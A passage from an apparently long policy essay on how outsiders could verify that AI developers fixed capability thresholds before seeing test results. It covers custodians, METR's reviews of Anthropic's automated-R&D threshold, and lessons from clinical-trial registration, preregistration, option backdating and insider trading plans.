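The paper discusses leaks at greater length than any other risk. It cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Reviews also cost money and take up management time. They can reach wrong conclusions, which may unfairly damage a company or falsely reassure the public, and employees may censor themselves in front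 of a reviewer.

Homewood and colleagues suggest borrowing remedies from other industries, such as secure reading rooms, a record of every file the reviewer opens, and a company liaison who coordinates the work. They add that the company can choose what to share. This is sensible for trade secrets but a problem for checking dates, because the company could withhold the one draft that matters.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how confident the auditor can be. AAL-1, "limited assurance", is an audit of one system over a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions of the model and sees limited private information about it and related decisions. AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. The auditor gets partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of training and testing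 logs, records of governance decisions and of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews with staff from several departments.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and says the most advanced developers should reach AAL-2 soon. The higher levels still need technical groundwork. AAL-2 is the first level that offers nearly everything the eight steps require for dating a threshold. But it provides only samples of the logs, which could easily miss a single early test. An auditor who wants to know when testing began needs the complete log for the relevant months.

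Developers had promised little of this when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of their frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The median was 20 percent in risk governance, the category that covers audits and transparency. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75 percent in that category. Seven of the twelve scored zero even for involving an internal auditor. The grades cover written promises, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

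### Leaving a dated copy with a custodian

A custodian, such as an accounting firm or a government body like the UK's AI Security Institute, receives the developer's unpublished thresholds, records the date and keeps the file. When the developer announces a result, the custodian compares the announcement with the file. This is a much simpler job than an auditor's because the custodian doesn't need access to the model or have to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

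If OpenAI had left its indicative thresholds with a custodian in April 2025, the custodian could have told the public in February 2026 whether OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High at the score it had chosen ten months earlier, without revealing the score or the test.

Unlike a published hash, this arrangement lets someone outside the developer read the text. A custodian would notice if the file contained ten cut scores or referred to another document for the number. It could also open the file if the developer claimed to have lost its own copy. The public has to trust the custodian, but if the developer also publishes a hash of the file on the day of the handover, neither party can swap the text later.

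A developer could give different versions of its commitments to different custodians, so its safety framework should name the custodian whose copy is authoritative. That custodian should also publicly report each time the developer replaces the file, even if the contents stay secret. Otherwise the developer could submit a new version the evening before an announcement, and the custodian could truthfully confirm the next day that the announced version matched the one on file.

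A confidentiality agreement could undo these protections if it let the developer decide whether the custodian may speak. The custodian needs at least the right to say whether the announcement matched the file and, if the developer replaced the file, when.

Thieves also target custodians. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A file of questions about making a pathogen would be a more valuable target than the key or those systems, so a developer might leave its cut scores with an accounting firm and its most dangerous questions with a government institute that already handles secrets.

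A custodian can't rule out that the developer's staff saw a test score before it submitted its commitments, unless the developer also submits a record of when training began.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has come closest to the reviewer's role in practice, though it used to disclaim that role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a forum post, quotes METR as saying that it had piloted informal tests with Anthropic and OpenAI but did not yet have formal arrangements committing companies to give it access.

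Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its current models is low. METR reads the argument along with nonpublic material and says whether it agrees. This differs from a compliance review, in which reviewers would check whether Anthropic had followed its policy, although they might be able to use the same files.

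For METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the company was leaving out. For the review of the February 2026 report, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to mark where its conclusions rested on private evidence.

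METR (2026) did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about using its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research. Anthropic nonetheless gave METR much deeper access a few months later.

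METR takes no payment for this work, though its *Featured Research* page says that companies provide access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. It is funded by donations and reported around $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. In the scheme Homewood and colleagues propose, the developer would pay its reviewer. METR avoids that conflict of interest but has another, because it needs Anthropic's permission to return.

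Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company over a longer period. In October 2026 it announced that METR would have access like an employee's, and it also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy, as evaluators. An embedded evaluator could be present when the company approves a threshold and when it first tests a model, and would not have to reconstruct the order from old files. The value of the arrangement depends largely on whether it covers draft policies and leadership meetings. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff also risk coming to see things as the staff do.

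### The November 2026 assessment

METR's most detailed look inside Anthropic began before the October announcement and was separate from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, set out to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. According to extracts that thezvi reproduces, they also saw test scores for unreleased models, years of data on training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's internal analyses. In a few cases Anthropic judged the information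 too sensitive to share. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. Their help must have made the evidence easier for METR to understand, but it also means that the company's own experts shaped part of that evidence.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. By this measure, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

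Unreleased models made a big difference to METR's figure. It was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Few outsiders would otherwise have known these dates. The months when training started would be more useful for checking whether a commitment came before a result.

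METR's choices about the analysis mattered even more. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those choices, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR was confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of Anthropic expanding its computing power faster. It guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that they were working around 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave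 them little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Readers can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

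Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a fair reason to hide a training method, but a much weaker one to hide the date of a decision or test, which would help a competitor far less. A reviewer who checks the order of events could therefore insist on publishing the dates and let the company decide what else to publish.

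### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says it is not close to having. The other is a doubling in the pace of improvement, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues. The threshold applies when Anthropic can "observe or expect" all this.

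Zinner links to the policy without naming its version. The newest version Anthropic lists is 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, and in November Zinner found nothing on the policy page newer than an August risk report. The policy's wording was therefore almost certainly public before METR arrived on 12 August.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, compared its findings with this text and wrote, as thezvi quotes her, that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". METR's central estimate was close to two, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no clear bottleneck ahead, so each part of the definition had some support.

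Anthropic had said otherwise in its August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, which METR had also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

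METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. So the public report was not clearly wrong, but it expressed more certainty than its authors had.

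METR's most useful finding about what a developer knew and when was that people at Anthropic had written down by August that they might be past the threshold. METR learned this simply by reading both versions, and no one could have learned it from the public one alone.

The threshold's timing is less clear. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, seven months before version 3.3, so Anthropic probably had some evidence of it when it last revised the policy. An older version may have contained the same wording, but even so, the public record doesn't establish that Anthropic chose a factor of two without knowing about the acceleration. If it chose that number to avoid the consequences of meeting the threshold, it failed, because it declared the threshold met less than six months after version 3.3 took effect.

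A bigger gap is that the policy, as Zinner describes it, sets the factor but not how to measure it. METR's index gives 1.9 with Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4, well short of a doubling, with every developer's models. Someone who had seen both numbers could defend either method, so the choice of method can decide the outcome just as a cut score can. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. To settle such a case in advance, Anthropic would have had to name the index, the models and the baseline period along with the factor. A reviewer could do the same for its own analysis and leave the plan with a custodian before seeing any data.

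Anthropic gave its answer in stages. On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic had already said, in the amended prospectus for its planned public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this particular model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it filed another amendment to the prospectus, saying it had determined that the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

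These statements are consistent because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. This is sensible because test scores lag behind the research that produces them. But a finding about expectations depends on forecasts, and the evidence Anthropic redacted included forecasts for future models. Outsiders can see that the company reached its finding by 10 November, but they cannot tell when it first expected the doubling.

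Zinner could follow these changes because the US securities regulator keeps a dated public copy of every version of a prospectus, much as a custodian would. Between 26 October and 10 November, Anthropic dropped the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

It was unclear what Anthropic had to do next. The policy sets out plans for this point, including much closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, ambitious security research and systematic tests for misalignment. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. In the 10 November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

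On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would start training its next base model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment first. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

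A custodian with a copy of the training schedule could have answered the first complaint, and an embedded evaluator could answer the second. For now the best evidence is the prospectus of 26 October, in which Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to delay a new base model by more than a month. If this is the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes, Anthropic decided on it at least 15 days before it told investors it had met the threshold. In that case, the delay may have been a response to the same evidence, but the announcement can't have caused it.

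## What dated records achieved in medicine, psychology and stock options

AI developers have had to decide only a handful of times whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, which is too few to measure how often companies change their terms after seeing a score. Medicine, psychology and executive pay offer thousands of cases in which people could gain by choosing a criterion or a date after seeing the result. Medicine and psychology introduced dated records to prevent this. For stock options, a faster reporting deadline made it harder to choose a date with hindsight, although lawmakers had not adopted it for that purpose. Researchers have since measured how well these records worked.

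### The medical journals' registration rule

A trial of a heart drug may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays. If the drug does nothing and researchers test 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking like a real effect by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Researchers should therefore name a primary outcome, the measure on which the drug succeeds or fails, before the trial starts. Presenting a different measure as the main result afterwards is called outcome switching, and it is much like moving a cut score.

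In September 2004, *Clinical Trial Registration*, a statement by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), announced a rule against selective reporting. The editors of 11 medical journals, including The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry. For trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register by the start of enrollment, while trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The registry had to be free to read, searchable and run by a nonprofit organization. Each entry had to give the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients and the key dates.

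Researchers responded quickly, because they wanted to publish in these journals. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's registry, held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month after it took effect, and more than 40,000 by April 2007 (Laine, Horton and colleagues, *Update on Trials Registration*, 2007).

Many of the entries, however, were late or vague. Of 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in leading journals and indexed in 2008, only 147 (46 percent) had a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended, and that test is more lenient than the editors' rule. Of the rest, 89 were not registered, 48 were registered after completion, and 39 were registered without a clear primary outcome.

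Even among the 147 properly registered trials, 46 published an outcome that differed in some way from the registered one. In 23 of these, readers could tell what kind of result the discrepancy favored, and in 19 of the 23 it favored a statistically significant one. Such a lopsided split would be unlikely if researchers had changed their outcomes for reasons unrelated to the data.

### Heart trials before and after registration

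The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). It covers all 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on.

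Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64 percent compared the treatment with a placebo, against 60 percent of the earlier ones. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made success more likely if it had any effect.

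In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a registered primary outcome, they might have presented that measure as the main finding, which would have brought the share of successful trials close to the old 57 percent.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop. Registration began for all the trials at the same point, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The sample is also small. But whatever caused the drop, the 12 trials with a benefit on another measure show how much room the researchers had to select among measures.

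### What journals did about switched outcomes

A registry entry reveals a switched outcome only if somebody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

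In 58 of the 67 trials (87 percent), Goldacre and colleagues found at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The researchers had correctly reported 76 percent of their planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. These figures count every departure, including minor ones, and don't show how many changed a trial's conclusion. (Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own plan, and said so.)

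The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter, while The Lancet printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. Editors at the New England Journal said that any interested reader could compare the documents. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this comparison took between one and seven hours per trial.

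Editors at the Annals of Internal Medicine objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that changing an outcome can improve a trial. These are reasonable grounds for allowing changes, but not for leaving them undisclosed. For one of the Annals trials, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. Even if all three had been accurately dated, readers would not have known which one was the plan. An AI developer would create the same problem if its public framework and internal documents gave different cut scores.

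### Registration after the fact

Twenty years after the editors' announcement, many researchers still register trials late. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites recent estimates that researchers registered 58.6 percent of rheumatology trials and 69 percent of Swiss trials in advance. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 gastroenterology trials published between 2017 and 2021. Researchers registered 249 of them (69 percent) in advance, 63 late and 50 not at all.

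Blanco and colleagues examined 176 trials, submitted between 2019 and 2021, that The BMJ's editors had flagged as improperly registered. Because the sample includes only flagged trials, it cannot be used to estimate how common improper registration is. Researchers had registered 146 of the trials late, with a median delay of 193 days after the first patient enrolled. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176, and 96 of these appeared in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule on registration. Researchers openly acknowledged the improper registration in only 24 of the published papers.

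The BMJ had also begun asking authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have been confused, for example because American law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls. But a developer's statement that it set its threshold in time deserves no more trust than these answers.

Late registration can be detected only if the trial's start date is right. The registry records when an entry arrives, but the researchers supply the start date and can edit it later. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, downloaded every past version of the entries for 11,908 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015. In 235 of them (2 percent), the researchers later changed the start date from before registration to after it, which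 made a late registration look timely. In 158 of these, they made the change after the trial had finished.

Holst and Carlisle acknowledge that some of the edits may be honest corrections. But 113 of the trials had a published paper, and none of those papers mentioned the changed date. Twelve explicitly claimed that the trial had been registered in advance. The current registry entry would have misled a reader, because only the version history showed the change.

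Some reviewers now exclude trials that were registered late or not at all, though journals often accept them. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* describes a check of COVID-19 trials for reviews that combine the evidence from many studies. The reviewers excluded 12 unregistered and 39 late-registered trials. They held back 13 more because the start date in the paper did not match the one in the registry. Exclusion greatly reduces a trial's influence on treatment, even if a famous journal published it.

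### Psychologists who preregistered their plans

Psychologists adopted a voluntary version of registration in the 2010s, after other researchers could not reproduce many well-known findings. In preregistration, researchers post their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis in a public repository before they see the data. Some journals print a badge on papers that report preregistered studies.

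In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked all 23 papers that earned this badge in the journal Psychological Science from February 2015 to November 2017. The papers had 38 plans in total. The researchers had to set aside 11 plans before making any comparisons, seven because they lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis, and four because it was unclear which document was the final plan.

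Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plans completely, 1 disclosed every departure, and 24 had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed. Researchers had changed the analysis without full disclosure in 13 studies and the rules for excluding participants in 12. Either change can turn a failed result into a successful one, just as a developer could lower a model's score by dropping the questions it answered best.

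Claesen and colleagues did not count a departure when a plan was too vague to contradict the paper, so the true number may be higher. They also don't claim that the researchers acted in bad faith. In one study, the plan called for 80 children, but the researchers recruited 81 by mistake and said so. Readers told of a departure like that can see that it hardly matters.

Posting a plan before a study may not have changed how often psychologists reported positive results. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (*Preregistration in practice*, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 ordinary ones on similar topics from the same years. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences.

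Earlier comparisons were more favorable to preregistration. According to van den Akker and colleagues, one found positive results in 64 percent of preregistered papers and 79 percent of others, and a second found 48 and 66 percent. But both included Registered Reports, a stricter format that they left out. The preregistered studies they examined also had larger samples than the non-preregistered ones, which makes real effects easier to detect. The larger samples could have raised the share of positive results and hidden a fall in false positives.

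### Preregistering after the data are known

A repository's timestamp shows when researchers posted a plan, not when they collected the data. A psychologist can run an experiment in March, analyze it in April, post a plan in May that predicts the result, and submit the paper in September as a preregistered study. The timestamp would be genuine, and the plan would match the paper. The psychologist could also post several plans and mention only the one that predicted the result, as a developer could with several sealed thresholds.

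Claesen and colleagues planned to record whether researchers had preregistered during or after data collection, but found this infeasible. The preregistration badge relied on the researchers' own declaration, and nobody reviewed their plans. To check the timing, an outsider would need the equivalent of a not-before date for the data collection, such as when a laboratory first received the equipment or a polling firm first recruited participants.

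Registered Reports make this trick harder. Researchers submit their plan to a journal, which sends it to reviewers and decides, before anyone knows the results, whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. The result was positive in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

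The gap is very large, but the two groups of papers also differed in other ways. Scheel and colleagues did not match the papers by topic, and researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they are unsure about. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both plausibly explain part of the gap. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) mention that parapsychologists had used a prototype of the format long before, and that those reports also contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

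A Registered Report differs from a timestamp in three relevant ways. Someone other than the author reads the plan while it can still change, so a plan without a sample size or an analysis is unlikely to be accepted. The journal commits to publishing the study before the results are known, so researchers gain much less from a positive finding. Reviewers also often ask for changes to the experiment. A researcher who had secretly collected the data already would then have data from the wrong experiment, unless the changes were unimportant.

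AI developers could copy this by having an outside reviewer approve the threshold, the test and the safeguards before training begins, and by committing to publish the result whatever it was. The reviewer could ask for harder questions or a different scoring rule, which would make any score the developer had already obtained privately less useful. But approval in advance would not remove the developer's reason to cheat, because it would still face a delay or expensive safeguards if its model crossed a threshold, whereas a psychologist whose experiment fails loses little once the journal has accepted the plan.

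### Stock options with convenient dates

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. Suppose a board decides on 30 June, when the share price is $26, to give its chief executive 100,000 options. If the paperwork is dated 3 June, when the price was $20, the executive can buy at $20 and is immediately $600,000 better off. This practice, called backdating, is not illegal in itself, but a company that hides it misstates its accounts.

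Erik Lie, a finance professor, detected backdating without seeing any company's paperwork. In *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), he examined 5,977 awards to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. When awards did not follow a regular schedule, share prices tended to do unusually badly before the stated date and unusually well after it. This pattern would appear if somebody had looked back over recent prices and picked a date when the price was low.

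Executives might also have produced the rise by arranging to receive options just before they announced good news. Lie therefore separated the movements of each company's shares from those of the whole stock market, and found that the market also tended to do badly before the awards and well after them. Executives could hardly have foreseen the market's movements, so at least some companies must have chosen their award dates afterwards.

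Before 29 August 2002, American companies could often wait until 45 days after the end of the financial year to report a grant, so a January grant could stay unreported for more than a year. From that date, the law required executives to report grants within two business days. Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern Around Executive Stock Option Grants?*, found that the price pattern then became much weaker. The remaining pattern appeared mostly in the few days between the grant and the report, and among grants that executives reported late. If good timing of announcements had caused the pattern, a faster reporting deadline should have made little difference.

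In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* (2009), Heron and Lie estimated how many grants companies had manipulated. For each grant, they compared the share's return in the weeks after the stated date with its return in the weeks before. If companies had dated the grants honestly, the later return should be higher about as often as it is lower. If it is higher for 61.5 grants in every 100 and lower for 38.5, the surplus of 23 suggests that roughly 23 were manipulated.

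Randall Heron and Erik Lie estimated that companies manipulated 23 percent of unscheduled stock option grants to top executives between 1996 and August 2002, when a rule took effect requiring companies to report grants within two business days. They put the share at 10 percent after the rule, but about 20 percent among grants reported late. They also estimated that about 29 percent of companies manipulated at least one grant between 1996 and 2005. Their method can't prove that any particular grant was backdated, since an honest board will sometimes grant options at a low price by chance.

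### What carries over to AI developers

The two-day rule worked because it left almost no time for hindsight. An executive who reports a grant at once can't wait to see how the share price moves and then choose the grant's date. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from backdating an internal cut score, but it would not prevent the developer from setting the score after a private test. The invented company in the first section would easily have met a two-day deadline, even though its policy writers had already heard the result of the February trial.

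For AI, the start of testing is therefore the harder date to establish, as the start of a trial is in medicine. Registries date the plan reliably but depend on researchers to report when the trial began. A register of AI thresholds would need a start date from a source that the developer cannot edit, or at least a version history that shows every edit. Blanco and colleagues recommend that papers print the exact registration and enrollment dates and a link to the registry entry. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* already lists the registry, registration number and registration date as items to report. A system card could likewise print the date of the governing version of the commitments next to the dates when training and testing began.

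Lie could look for price patterns across thousands of dated option grants. The closest equivalent for AI would be a surplus of scores just below the cut score. Suppose that honest developers whose models land near a cut score fall below it half the time, and that developers manipulate 23 percent of such cases to get below it, as companies did with options. Then 61.5 percent of the scores would fall below. Distinguishing this from an honest 50 percent would take about 150 cases, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection. There have been only a handful of such cases, and OpenAI, for one, does not publish its cut scores.

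Only blatant manipulation would be detectable in so few cases. An honest developer would have about a 3 percent chance of having five models in a row score just below the cut score. Such a run would therefore suggest manipulation, but the developer would already have released all five models.

There are also few enough major AI releases that an outsider could spend a week on each one and still keep up, reading the documents every time instead of relying on statistics. In medicine, Goldacre and colleagues needed up to seven hours for each trial and would have had to check thousands to cover a year of research.

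Developers need to be able to correct a bad threshold, because a safety framework covers one model after another while the science changes, whereas a medical trial normally has one plan and ends after a few years. CONSORT's requirement to disclose each change and give the reason would therefore suit developers better than a ban on revisions, provided the disclosure also includes what the developer knew at the time. Under that rule, Anthropic's log entry for version 3.3 would have had to mention the model that met the old wording.

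Registration also needs somebody who will act on a mismatch. The editors' threat to refuse publication produced thousands of new entries within months, but many journals still published trials that were registered late. Readers of an AI developer's system card can't block the card or the model's release. They can only decline to give the developer credit for an unproven commitment, much as the COVID-19 reviewers set aside trials that were registered late.

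### Proposals to preregister AI evaluations

A few people have proposed preregistration for AI. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes checkpoints at each stage of building and running an AI system, with measurable limits on performance, safety, legal compliance and environmental costs. A system that fails to meet a limit would not move to the next stage. The design comes with a preregistered protocol for judging whether the checkpoints work, which fixes the criteria for success before anyone collects data. Catapang separates the protocol from the later testing to prevent "post-hoc threshold tuning".

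The order is right, but the plan covers a test of Catapang's own framework, which has no results yet. The plan doesn't bind any developer to a threshold for dangerous capabilities. PRML, the tool for sealing an evaluation's terms before a test, comes closer to doing that.

A register of AI thresholds could borrow most of its fields from the medical editors' list:

| Trial registry | Equivalent for an AI threshold |
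|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The capability threshold in words |
| Primary outcome | The test and cut score that decide the matter |
| Secondary outcomes | Other tests the developer will report |
| Eligibility criteria | Which versions of the model count, and with which tools |
| Target number of patients | Number of questions, and of attempts at each |
| Start date | When training began and when staff first ran a relevant test |
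| Date data are complete | When the developer had its official result |

An entry must be this specific because a detail such as the number of attempts can change the verdict. In Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 Opus, the model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass 89 percent of such tasks under that rule, but only 20 percent if a single attempt counted. A register that gave the test and a cut score of 50 percent, but not the number of attempts, would let the developer choose the verdict after the test.

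## Rules that make late changes visible or costly

A developer can prove that it published a cut score of 60 in January and still avoid being bound by it in March. If the model scores 64, the developer can publish a new version with a cut score of 70 before anyone acts on the result. The January date is still genuine, but that version no longer applies. An early date therefore has little value unless something stops the developer from changing the commitment after the result arrives, or makes the change conspicuous or burdensome.

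Economists call such an obstacle a commitment device. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options, because others then believe their promises and threats. He later described a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addicts, including doctors. A doctor would write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use, and the clinic would mail it if a test found cocaine. The doctor could still get cocaine, but a relapse would now have serious consequences, and the doctor couldn't take the letter back in a weak moment.

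In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why even a sincere plan may need such a device. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not build flood defenses there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the better policy, so the government builds the defenses. People foresee this and build houses there, even though the government meant what it said.

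An AI developer is in a similar position. Before training, it may prefer to hold back any model that scores above 60. By the time a model scores 64, the company has spent the training money, customers are waiting, and a competitor may release something next month. Releasing the model may look best even to the people who wrote the rule.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also recommended procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies, such as a two-year delay before new economic rules take effect.

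### Executives' trading plans

Since 2000, American securities law has had a similar rule for executives' share sales. Executives may not trade on important information that the public lacks, but they nearly always have some. Rule 10b5-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets an executive write a plan for future trades while unaware of any such information. If the executive later learns something important, the planned trades can still go ahead, and the plan serves as a defense against a charge of insider trading. The defense requires that the plan came before the knowledge, just as an if-then commitment has to come before the test results that trigger it.

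The original rule set no minimum time between adopting a plan and trading under it. In *Gaming the System*, Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021) examined more than 20,000 plans and found that some executives had used them for large, well-timed sales. They identified three warning signs: a short gap between adoption and the first trade, a plan with only one trade, and a first trade before the company announced its results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Sales of this last kind tended to come before considerable falls in the share price. As with backdated stock options, the price pattern can't prove what any one executive knew.

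In December 2022 the SEC introduced waiting periods between adopting a trading plan and trading under it. A director or senior officer must now wait 90 days, or until two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter in which the plan was adopted, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. If an officer adopts a plan on 10 January and the company files its first-quarter report on 5 May, the officer cannot sell under the plan before 7 May. By then the public has the results that the officer might have guessed in January, so the officer's early knowledge gives much less advantage.

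The SEC also made the wait harder to avoid. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as adopting a new plan, so it restarts the wait. With some exceptions, executives cannot have overlapping plans, because they could then choose the one that suited later events. When officers and directors adopt a plan, they must certify that they have no important undisclosed information. Companies must disclose each quarter which officers and directors adopted or ended a plan.

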